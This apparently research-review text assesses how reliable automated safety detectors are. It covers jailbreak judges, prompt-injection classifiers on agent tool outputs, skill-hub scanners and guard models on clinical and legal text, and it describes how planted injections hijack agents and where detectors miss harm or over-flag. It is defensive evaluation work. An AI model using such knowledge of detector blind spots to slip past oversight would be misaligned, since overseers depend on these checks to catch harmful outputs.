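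People judged 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the StrongREJECT flags in the sample were false positives. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. It also reports that the number of responses falls steadily from rating 1 to rating 5, which fits a harmless majority. The sample mixes attacks that generate very different numbers of responses, so these figures don't measure the classifier's precision on a typical benchmark.

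The researchers then tested four other detectors on these responses: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. The paper calls them judges, but this report counts them as classifiers because all four are models trained for this kind of task. The researchers selected 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of model and attack, so random guessing would be right half the time. The detectors' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text but 53% according to a figure caption. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

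A badly placed cut-off could produce such results even if a detector's scores were informative. The researchers therefore calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. JailJudge's AUROC on responses from Llama 3.1 8B was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so no cut-off would have made it a good detector for those responses.

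These figures cover only hard cases. StrongREJECT had already removed nearly all the plain refusals, which the other detectors would probably have correctly labeled harmless, and kept the harmless responses that look harmful to a classifier. Accuracy was 57% on the remaining responses but could be much higher on the full set.

The audit also can't measure how much harm the detectors miss in a whole test, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed, some of which may have been harmful. Medical statisticians call a similar problem verification bias. It arises when mostly patients who test positive on a quick test get the definitive one, so few of the quick test's misses are found.

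### Why repeated attempts collect false positives

Hard cases have a large effect on the results of attacks that make many attempts. The earlier calculation for 50 harmless responses applies to any number of tries. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, independently each time, the probability of at least one false flag in N tries is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

A detector with a specificity of 99.9% has a 63% chance of recording at least one successful attack in 1,000 attempts on a model that resisted all of them.

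| Tries per request | f = 0.01% | f = 0.1% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As with garak's phrase lists, the errors are not really independent, so the true totals will be lower than the formula predicts.

Real failures also become more likely with more tries, so a higher success rate isn't necessarily an error, but the extra successes are less likely to be real than the early ones. Suppose a model gets 100 requests. It answers 20 of them harmfully half the time and never answers the other 80 harmfully. The detector catches all harm but has an f of 0.1%. With one try each, about 10 requests count as successes, and nearly all of them are real. With 1,000 tries each, all 20 vulnerable requests count, but so do about 51 of the 80 safe ones. The attack success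 rate is then 71%, although the model can be made to fail on only 20% of the requests.

Schwinn and colleagues compared jailbreak attacks and found that Best-of-N had the highest success rate by the detector's count. After they multiplied each attack's rate by the detector's precision, a correction tested in a later section, Best-of-N had the lowest. They conclude that a single flag from the detector is poor evidence that an attack like Best-of-N has worked.

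They advise collecting several flagged responses for each request. If each flag has a probability p of being correct, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k flags is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In their sample, 22% of flags were correct overall, so with p = 0.22 this probability would be 22% for one flag and 92% for ten. But ten flags on the same request may all be wrong for the same reason, in which case collecting more than one adds little.

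Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, had people check 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful and found a precision of 54% to 59%. Most of the success they had measured under repeated sampling remained after they corrected for false positives, because successful runs usually contained several flagged responses. Repeated sampling can therefore expose both real weaknesses and detector errors, and the proportion of each depends on the attack and the model.

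### When detectors agree

An obvious safeguard is to run several detectors and trust them when they agree. To test this, Schwinn and colleagues calculated a concordance score for their four detectors. If p is the share of detectors that flag a response, the score is

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where 0 × log₂ 0 counts as zero. A unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. They averaged the scores for each of the 100 requests and compared them with accuracy. For several requests the detectors were almost unanimous and mostly wrong.

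A second test held out one detector and measured its accuracy only on responses that all the others had misjudged. If the detectors made their mistakes independently, the held-out one should have been about as accurate there as elsewhere. Instead, one detector's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. Some of this drop could come from a shared tendency to flag almost everything in this sample, and some from errors caused by the same features of particular texts. Either way, another detector's agreement adds little evidence. Similarly, in the garak comparison, a majority vote of three judges was slightly less accurate than the best judge alone.

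Agreement among detectors is much more reliable on easy cases. Wan and colleagues ran eight detectors on the same 1,040 responses and then labelled all the responses by hand. The detectors were unanimous on 928, passing 918 and flagging 10. The published counts imply that only one to seven of these unanimous verdicts disagreed with the human labels. But all 918 passed responses contained a stock refusal phrase, so most were probably plain refusals that didn't need a vote among detectors. The detectors split on the other 112 responses, which included 39 of the 48 harmful ones.

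### Judges that miss harm

The Coin Flip audit is mainly about false positives. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) also measured misses, using 596 HarmBench responses that had each been labelled by three people. The set includes responses that detectors pass and ones they flag. Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general models, each instructed to judge whether the response complied with the harmful request.

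The precision and recall figures imply that 270 of the 596 responses (45%) were harmful by majority vote. That count makes it possible to calculate the failure rate each detector would have reported.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Reported rate (true rate 45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.901 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 36% |
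| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.621 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.571 | 3% |

The classifier overstates the failure rate by about a sixth. The two Qwen judges are nearly always right when they flag something, but they miss most of the harm. A tester who used the smaller judge would conclude that the model is safe. This flaw is hard to see from the smaller judge's accuracy of 57%, since a detector that flagged nothing would reach 55%.

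Gao recommends classifiers over judges for scoring attacks, but the data support that only for judges like the three tested. These were small models, compressed to run on a single graphics card, and Gao did not tune their instructions. The classifier also had an advantage because its developers had assembled these responses to validate it.

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) suggests why small judges miss so many harmful answers. Eight judges sorted the same 900 responses into four classes: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. They labelled between 1.0% and 24.8% of the responses as compliance, and the three smallest conventional models gave the three lowest figures. These three mostly put harmful answers in the evasion class, which the instructions define partly by an answer's style.

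On a second set of 900 responses, Llama 3.1 8B labeled none as compliant, while the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled 128 as compliant. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the responses, because most were clear refusals. Counting how often a judge uses each class would expose the problem without human labels. Human annotators, working on smaller samples, put compliance at about 27% and 28% in the two sets, higher than any of the eight judges. With samples that small, the difference between the annotators and the best judges could be partly chance.

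Larger judges with clearer instructions do better. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o with written criteria for harm and a yes-or-no answer agreed best with the human labels. Its counts give a precision of 83% and a recall of 81%. However, *MultiBreak* (2026) found that a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini raised far fewer false alarms than Llama Guard but agreed less well with people overall. Gao's data show a similar split between judges and classifier.

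### How the same classifier can look good and bad

The HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time in Gao's study and often little better than chance in the Coin Flip audit. Both results can be correct, because a false-positive rate depends on which harmless responses are in the sample.

The classifier wrongly flagged about 52 of the 326 harmless responses in Gao's data. Suppose StrongREJECT had screened that set first and flagged 65 of the harmless responses, including all 52 that the classifier also flagged. The classifier would have been right on only 13 of those 65, or 20%. If its recall stayed at 97%, its accuracy on a balanced sample of the flagged responses would be about 59%, close to the audit's results, even though it was right on 90% of the full set. This overlap in errors is assumed and probably extreme, but the audit did find that detectors tend to fail on the same responses.

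In Wan and colleagues' data, where most responses contained a stock refusal, the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged only 6 of 992 harmless responses (0.6%), compared with 16% in Gao's. Llama Guard 3, one of the four detectors in the audit, was right on 97.8% of all 1,040 responses, but its accuracy was between 80% and 86% on the 112 where the detectors disagreed. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors were false positives.

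Screening is unlikely to explain everything. The HarmBench classifier's recall also varied, from 97% of the harmful responses in Gao's set to 56% (27 of 48) in Wan and colleagues'. Of the 16 harmful responses it missed from Llama 3, 14 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. The classifier's instructions require an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, while the person labelling the responses counted fake news as harmful if it could plausibly do damage. Some of these misses therefore reflect different definitions of harm. The audit also counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, and its responses came from newer models than the ones used to validate the classifier.

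Such differences can change which model looks safer. The human labels in Wan and colleagues' study gave similar attack success rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3, 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A researcher using the classifier could have reported that Llama 3 was more robust, and one using the moderation tool could have reported the opposite. Only one person assigned the human labels, but the two detectors rank the models differently regardless of whether those labels are right.

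Neither Gao nor the Coin Flip audit shows how often detectors err across all the responses to current attacks on current models. Measuring this requires people to label both flagged and unflagged responses from the same test. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) comes closer, with 600 human labels for recent models and a detector that combines three automated evaluators. The detector wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. Its miss rate was highest in biology (33%) and lowest in cybersecurity (11.4%).

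For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that gave in most often, the researchers sampled 400 responses, half of them flagged by the detector and half not. Misses occur only among unflagged responses. If the detector flagged fewer than half of all responses, the sample contains too few unflagged ones, and unless the researchers reweighted it to match the full test, the published miss rate for these models is too low.

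## Prompt-injection detectors on the output of software tools

AI agents read what their software tools return, such as emails or bank records, and strangers write some of that text. An attacker can plant a prompt injection in text such as a calendar invitation, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo* that this problem arises because language models have no formal way to separate instructions from data.

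A common defence is a small classifier that checks every tool output before the agent reads it and blocks anything that looks like an injection. The classifier runs while the agent is working, so a false positive can stop a harmless task. False positives can also make the agent look safer than it is, because an agent that is blocked from finishing any task is also unable to carry out an attack.

### What the classifiers learn from

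Few developers publish their training data, but Li and Liu (2024) did for PIGuard, which they introduced in *InjecGuard* under that earlier name. They trained it on 61,089 harmless texts, including ordinary requests to chatbots, and 15,666 injections. Their sources had few attacks in formats such as CSV files, so they generated 435 more in 17 formats, including JSON, log files and web pages. They describe no matching set of harmless files, so the classifier may have learned to treat brackets and field names as signs of an attack, though 435 examples are a small share of the total.

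Single words can mislead these classifiers too. Li and Liu wrote 339 harmless sentences containing words that are common in attacks. In one, a programmer asks whether to ignore a warning. None of the four open-source detectors they tested classified as many as 60% of the sentences correctly, when guessing would get 50%. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) examines a simpler detector that adds up a weight for each word. That detector gave an 85% probability of injection to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking.

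### Harmless by construction

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on the text that agents read. The study uses two simulated workplaces. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in office work, team chat, travel and banking, and τ-bench has 675 in customer service for a shop and an airline. Both supply the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls with no language model and no attacker, which guaranteed that all 339 outputs from AgentDojo and all 1,533 from τ-bench were harmless. For comparison, Liu collected 7,504 passages of everyday text from web pages, business emails and the introductory pages of software projects.

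To measure recall, Liu planted published attacks in the simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. An earlier attempt had searched each output for the attack's exact words. AgentDojo had changed the line breaks, so the search missed one of the attacks and labelled every output containing it as harmless. Any detector that caught that attack would have been marked as producing a false positive.

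The table gives results for eight of the detectors. The flagged shares use each detector's normal cut-off, while recall uses a cut-off at which the detector flags 1% of harmless outputs.

| Detector | Everyday text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | τ-bench outputs flagged | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| TestSavant-L | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% |
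| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

Detectors' false-positive rates on everyday text poorly predicted their rates on tool output. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so a team that tested it on those would have expected few false positives. ProtectAI v2 and TestSavant-L flagged the same share of everyday text overall, but ProtectAI v2 flagged nine times as many AgentDojo outputs and 37 times as many τ-bench outputs as TestSavant-L did. Qualifire Sentinel had a much lower false-positive rate on tool output than on everyday text.

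The ranking of detectors on everyday text somewhat predicts their ranking on tool output, so Liu's conclusion that everyday text does not predict the rate on tool output is slightly too strong for rankings. The published rates put 68 of the 105 pairs of detectors in the same order on everyday text as on AgentDojo, and 33 in the opposite order. The rankings on the two agent benchmarks are much more similar, with 83 pairs in the same order and 15 reversed. A team would therefore learn more from testing detectors on a different agent's tool output than on everyday text.

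### Why a password confirmation looks like an attack

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a record with a single field, "message", containing "Password updated." PIGuard gave this record a score of 1.00, the highest possible, although it contains no instruction.

The format of the tool output causes many of the false alarms. AgentDojo returns its records in YAML and τ-bench in JSON, and both formats store data as named fields. When Liu removed the field names from a set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell by about two thirds, from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its recall at the normal cut-off barely changed.

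Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for where a text came from. It flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs when they were labeled "other" and 4.4% when the same outputs were labeled "tool result". But more context does not always help. When Liu also gave Sheltron the user's request, the rate rose to 69.7%, perhaps because its developers had not trained it to use that information.

### From flagged outputs to stopped tasks

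An agent usually needs several tool outputs to finish a task, and one false alarm can stop the task. Liu therefore counts a task as stopped if the detector flags any of its outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 102 of the 339 AgentDojo outputs (30.1%), so 67 of the 97 tasks (69.1%) counted as stopped.

The earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, also estimates the share of tasks stopped, where f is the share of harmless outputs flagged and n is the number of outputs in a task. AgentDojo tasks have 3.5 outputs on average, which gives 71% for ProtectAI v2, close to the real figure. PIGuard flagged 100 outputs, almost as many as ProtectAI v2, but stopped only 58 tasks because more of its false alarms fell in the same tasks. Longer tasks are more likely to be stopped. By this formula, even a false-positive rate of 1% would stop 18% of tasks with 20 outputs.

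Liu's experiment did not run an agent, so these stopped tasks were calculated rather than observed. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran real agents on 60 longer tasks. Without a detector or an attack, an agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of them. It completed none with ProtectAI's detector, 10% with PIGuard and 60% with Prompt Guard 2. The gap between 53% and 60% is only four tasks. These tasks are harder for a detector because each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction to log in on a checkout page.

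When the agent was under attack, ProtectAI's detector cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 0.85%, but the agent completed fewer than 1% of its users' tasks. The attack success rate alone doesn't show that failure. With Prompt Guard 2, the agent could still work when it wasn't under attack, but the attack success rate only fell to 27.2%.

### Recall beside each false-positive rate

A low false-positive rate may only mean that a detector rarely flags anything. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on AgentDojo, the detector DataSentinel flagged only 0.1% of clean outputs but missed 48.8% of injected ones. ProtectAI's detector flagged 28.4% of clean outputs, close to Liu's figure, and missed 22.0% of injected ones.

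Recall can also make a detector with many false alarms look better than it is. At its normal cut-off, ProtectAI v2 caught 58.6% of the injections in Liu's main AgentDojo test, where attacks appeared in 144 of the 339 outputs. The published counts imply that it also flagged about 44% of the clean versions of those 144 outputs, so adding an attack raised the share flagged by only about 15 points. For PIGuard, the share rose from about 42% to 73%.

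This is why Liu compares recall at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, where ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard catch almost no injections on AgentDojo. The flagged shares in the table use a different cut-off, so Horizon-Labs' 0.0% flagged share and 82.2% recall aren't directly comparable, and its recall at the normal cut-off may be lower. The AgentDojo figures also rest on only 195 distinct harmless outputs, each counted three times. A 1% limit allows only one or two distinct false alarms, so a single unusual output can shift the cut-off substantially. Liu also tested two general language models as judges, and one had a recall of 55%, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%.

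A detector's recall on one benchmark only weakly predicted its recall on another. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts, though not the attacks Liu used in the test. Horizon-Labs had the best recall on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched its training sources and found none of the benchmarks' attacks, but the sources did contain documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Recall seems to depend most on whether the training texts had the same form as the texts the detector will screen.

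Larger judges may avoid the trade-off between missed injections and false alarms. Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to find and remove injections, and its rates of both errors were below 0.3% on the AgentDojo benchmark. They were testing their own method on one benchmark, so the result may not hold for other agents' tools.

### Screening agent skills

Some detectors screen agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that people share on public hubs to help agents perform new tasks. Even harmless skills contain instructions by design, so *MalSkillBench* (2026) points out that a detector has to judge whether the instructions serve the task the skill advertises.

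In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) collected the audit reports on one hub, ClawHub, and found that NVIDIA's detector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills. They also tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Each row shows a detector's results at the setting with its highest F1.

| Detector | Harmless skills flagged | Recall |
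|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod (rules only) | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| skillscan-security (rules only) | 50.4% | 85.1% |
| skillspector with GPT-5.4 | 22.2% | 94.2% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 17.8% | 95.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 86.1% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 6.3% | 93.0% |

Every skill ClawHub-Mod flagged was malicious, but it missed 820 of the 886 malicious skills. Even skill-vetter would raise mostly false alarms on a real hub, where malicious skills are much rarer than in this test. Yang and colleagues cite a survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At that base rate, only about 2% of skill-vetter's flags would be correct.

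A scanner's error rates also depend on the rule that turns its findings into a verdict. Yang and colleagues counted only high-severity findings from Cisco's skill-scanner, with its language model switched off, and it flagged 12.0% of the harmless skills and 36.1% of the malicious ones. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) instead set a cut-off on the number of alerts, and on a different set of skills the scanner flagged 55% of the harmless ones and 91% of the malicious ones.

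Yang and colleagues sorted 2,790 findings behind the false positives by cause.

| What the detector objected to | Share of findings |
|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local data | 36% |
| Code that looked exploitable | 19% |
| A mismatch between description and behaviour | 12% |
| Text that resembled an injected instruction | 10% |
| Installing software or running remote code | 9% |
| Material that the detector could not fully inspect | 6% |
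| Content judged harmful | 3% |
| Doubtful software dependencies | 3% |
| Hidden or obscured content | under 1% |

Most of these findings concern real features of the skill, but the detector ignored what those features were for. For example, a detector blocked a skill that makes phone calls for the user because it sent its access key to the company that had issued the key. Such services normally identify their customers this way. Misreading is less common. In the category of exploitable code, 45% of the findings came from misread code or text, such as an example in the documentation that the detector took for code the skill would run. These misreadings account for about 8% of all the findings. Among the findings about instruction-like text, 40% came from words such as "system" or "policy" used in an unrelated sense. Because noisier detectors contribute more findings, these percentages would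 change with a different set of detectors.

The causes of misses depend on the type of detector. Detectors that used only rules missed mostly because they failed to recognise the malicious content, either because no rule covered it or because the rules looked for code and the skill used ordinary prose. In about three quarters of their misses, detectors with a language model found the problem but rated it too minor to block or dismissed it as harmless or outside their scope.

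Yang and colleagues added instructions aimed at these causes to skill-vetter and tested it on new skills. With GPT-5.4 on skills from MalSkillBench, false positives fell from an average of 66 in 150 to 9, and misses fell from 11 in 150 to 6. F1 improved in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3.6 on a benchmark not used in the analysis, where average misses rose from 109 to 114 of 154 malicious skills.

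## Toxicity and harm detectors on medical and other specialist language

Doctors and nurses routinely write about wounds, poisons, overdoses and suicide. A psychiatrist might record that a patient "denies any plan to kill himself", and a social worker might quote a violent husband's threats word for word. A detector that relies on vocabulary will tend to flag both of these invented examples, though they are harmless. It will tend to pass the instruction "Take two tablets every four hours", which could be fatal if the right dose is one tablet a day.

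Most of the detectors in this section are toxicity classifiers or guard models. Developers built toxicity classifiers to find insults and abuse in online comments. Guard models, such as Llama Guard, are newer classifiers that screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies.

### Words that set off toxicity classifiers

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, a free tool that scores comments for qualities such as toxicity, insult and profanity. Early versions gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned race, religion or gender. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) traces this to the training data, where most comments containing such words were toxic. The classifier therefore learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. Researchers found similar false positives in chess commentary, which describes white attacking black, and in tweets written in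 African American English.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings. Benign comments outnumbered toxic ones in every score band except the highest, where the two were about equal. At any cut-off, then, about half or more of the flagged comments in that sample would have been false positives.

Perspective has changed a lot since its early versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored a widely used set of prompts and found that about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic, while only about 200 went the other way. A new language model can therefore seem less toxic than an old one just because Perspective changed between the two tests. The rescoring doesn't prove that the newer scores are more accurate.

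Newer guard models can handle single alarming words fairly well. On XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with words like "kill", the guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. But *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its own guard model still sometimes fails to distinguish mentioning a sensitive subject from endorsing harm. It also argues that many of the model's apparent false positives are defensible because the benchmark's labels are doubtful.

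### Exam questions and hospital notes

Nobody appears to have published a good measurement of current guard models' false-positive rates on a large, representative sample of clinical text. The available figures come from exam questions, conversations about mental health, and a few hospital studies that accidentally triggered a filter.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) tested four guards on 1,000 harmless questions from US medical licensing exams and 1,100 harmful medical queries on topics such as covert poisoning. The paper's main text and appendix give different false-positive rates.

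| Guard | Harmful queries blocked | Exam questions blocked (main text) | Exam questions blocked (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 98.6% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 98.5% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 97.5% | 3.8% | – |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 46.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The discrepancy for ShieldGemma is large enough to change which open model looks best. Its recall is also uncertain, since the published count of 1,044 blocked queries out of 1,100 gives 94.9%. In both versions, OpenAI's tool rarely flags exam questions and misses more than half of the harmful queries.

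Clinicians might well ask the questions given as examples of wrongful blocking, such as which drugs ease breathing distress at the end of life, or how to prevent sedatives from slowing a patient's breathing in intensive care. These examples are much shorter than typical licensing exam questions, which usually describe a patient and offer several answers, so they may come from a different set. Exam questions are also a poor substitute for clinical notes, which are longer, messier and more likely to quote patients.

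Some hospital researchers encountered the problem while using language models for other work. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, safety filters for violence or self-harm blocked 3 of 1,020 admission notes (0.3%). In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, Microsoft's Azure content filter blocked 3 of 200 emergency-department notes (1.5%). Because so few notes were blocked, the true rates could plausibly range from 0.1% to 0.9% in the first study and from 0.3% to 4.3% in the second.

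These rates are low, but the blocked notes are unlikely to be a random sample. If a filter removes notes about assaults and self-harm, a study that drops those notes will under-represent the patients they describe. A filter can also disrupt some tasks more than others. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* reports that the default filter was blocking prompts with language it classified as violent, which made a custom configuration necessary.

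*MultiTurnPSB* (2026) reports much higher rates for two judges meant to protect medical chatbots. The one built on Claude Sonnet flagged 16% of harmless prompts, and the one built on GPT-4.1-mini flagged 45%. The study interprets the 45% as the share of safe patient queries that a deployed system would flag. But the harmless prompts were 100 from XSTest, a non-medical set designed to trip up detectors, so real patients' questions could produce a much lower rate.

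### Therapy and suicide risk

The definition of harm matters even more in conversations about mental health. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) tested three guards on 258 therapy conversations, of which human raters judged 154 high-quality and 104 low-quality. OpenAI's tool flagged 2%, ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice. Without that category, it would have flagged roughly 3%, close to the other two.

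These flag rates are not false-positive rates, because some of the conversations may have deserved a flag. Still, giving advice is a normal part of a therapist's work. Llama Guard correctly applies its developer's definition when it flags such advice, but a tester who reports the result as "28% unsafe" is using the wrong definition for therapy.

Suicide is a harder case because a detector may be meant to find content that a platform might not want to host, as in moderation, or people who are in danger, as in a crisis service. A clinician's question about suicidal thoughts can fit the first category but not the second.

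*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), from the health company Verily, compared its own filter with two general tools on 1,800 messages. The published rates imply that 126 of the messages (7%) were about suicide. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* gives similar figures for a specialised detector in about 170,000 real chats. The flagged and true shares below are calculated from the published figures.

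| Detector | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Share flagged | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 94.4% | 99.0% | 87.5% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 67.5% | 82.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% | 7.0% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 76.2% | 51.8% | 10.6% | 50.2% | 7.0% |
| Peer-support detector | 87.5% | 90.5% | 46.1% | 16.1% | 8.5% |

A researcher who used OpenAI's tool to count messages about suicide would report three times the true share, even though the tool missed a third of those messages. With NeMo, the count would be seven times too high. Some of the false positives may not have been harmless, because the dataset also contains messages about other crises. Verily also had an interest in the comparison and tested its filter on its own dataset. In the peer-support study, the human moderators who supplied the reference labels could act on the detector's flags, so their labels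 may have matched the detector's more often than independent labels would have.

*Beyond Simulations*, a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash by its developer, had clinicians check such flags. A judge read 10,000 real sessions four times each and flagged the 576 in which at least one reading found possible suicide or self-harm risk. Ash's own safety classifier had already detected 300 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 276, found no such risk in 231, and confirmed 45 cases that the classifier had missed. So at least 40% of the judge's flags were wrong, and more if any of the 300 were also mistakes. Flagging a session after a single positive reading makes false positives more likely, but it should also reduce misses.

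General moderation tools are also bad at measuring how serious a risk is. The tools tested in *Beyond the Flag* (2026) separated severe posts from milder ones fairly well, with an F1 of 0.86, but put far too many posts in the "attempt" category. Their F1 for suicidal thoughts without an attempt was only 0.175. The best language model with clinical instructions had an average F1 of 0.562 across the categories, against 0.395 for the best moderation tool. *Beyond the Flag* attributes the gap to the tools being designed to flag posts rather than grade them. This is plausible, but the language models differed from the tools in both the model and the instructions, so the comparison can't show how much the instructions helped.

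Simple rules have similar problems. *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* applied screening rules to 139 AI-written summaries of counselling sessions. The rules flagged 55% for overly medical language and 41% for possibly unsupported content. The authors warn against treating these figures as rates of clinical error or unsafe summaries, since the flags only mark summaries for a person to check.

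### Legal text

Guards can vary even more on legal text than on medical text. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports false-positive rates for twelve risk categories based on the California Bar. The average rate was 90% for Llama Guard 2, 60% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 63% for Llama Guard 4. It was zero for the original Llama Guard, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and LLM Guard.

The zeros may only mean that these three hardly ever flag legal text. The samples also look small, apparently 25 or 30 harmless texts per category, since the published rates are all multiples of 1/25 or 1/30. That is enough to show that some guards perform terribly on these texts, but the exact percentages matter less and may not apply to ordinary contracts or court filings.

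### Dangerous answers in calm language

False negatives are harder to count because someone has to know that the answer is wrong. In August 2024, 46 people, 18 of them with a clinical background, spent about two hours looking for harmful answers from four language models. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the 32 prompts the participants reported. They asked what a well-meaning clinician might ask, whereas most medical red-teamers assume a user who wants to cause harm.

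In one case, a clinician asked which of two patients should get a liver transplant first and gave a severity score for only one of them. The model assumed the other patient's score was lower and used this to justify its choice. In another, a patient had pain shooting down her leg, and the model recommended a knee replacement although her symptoms suggested sciatica or an inflamed bursa. Neither answer contains anything a toxicity classifier would flag. But the workshop did not run a detector on the answers, and participants reported only failures, so its results can't show how often a detector would miss such answers or how common they are.

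A judge with medical knowledge should do better, but an empathetic tone can mislead it. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested eleven models on 690 clinical scenarios. GPT-5 scored the answers, and people then checked 760 of them, about 10%. Most of the corrections were in cases involving suicidal thoughts, chest pain or drug interactions. GPT-5 had given too much credit to answers that sounded empathetic but left out a necessary safety step, such as sending the patient for urgent care.

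The authors, who all work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells AI software for healthcare, conclude that automated scoring needs clinicians' oversight. They report that clinicians changed "a substantial fraction" of the scores they reviewed. The reviewers checked every high-risk and disputed case but only a sample of the routine ones, so this fraction would overstate the judge's error rate on all the answers and is less informative than the pattern of errors.

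Better answers may also be harder to judge. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* describes a judge that screened advice to simulated or test patients and replaced any answer it marked incorrect with a referral to a clinician. The published counts show how many real errors the judge caught.

| Model | Responses | Errors | Errors the judge caught |
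|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 251 | 80 | 53 (66%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 237 | 52 | 23 (44%) |
| OpenAI o3 | 231 | 15 | 3 (20%) |

Mistral Large made errors about five times as often as o3, but the judge caught Mistral Large's errors about 16 times as often as o3's. Counting only the caught errors would therefore have exaggerated o3's advantage. The judge's 20% recall on o3's errors is based on just 15 errors, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower. The judge also removed only one harmful error each from o3 and GPT-4.1, and the study did not penalise it for replacing correct answers.

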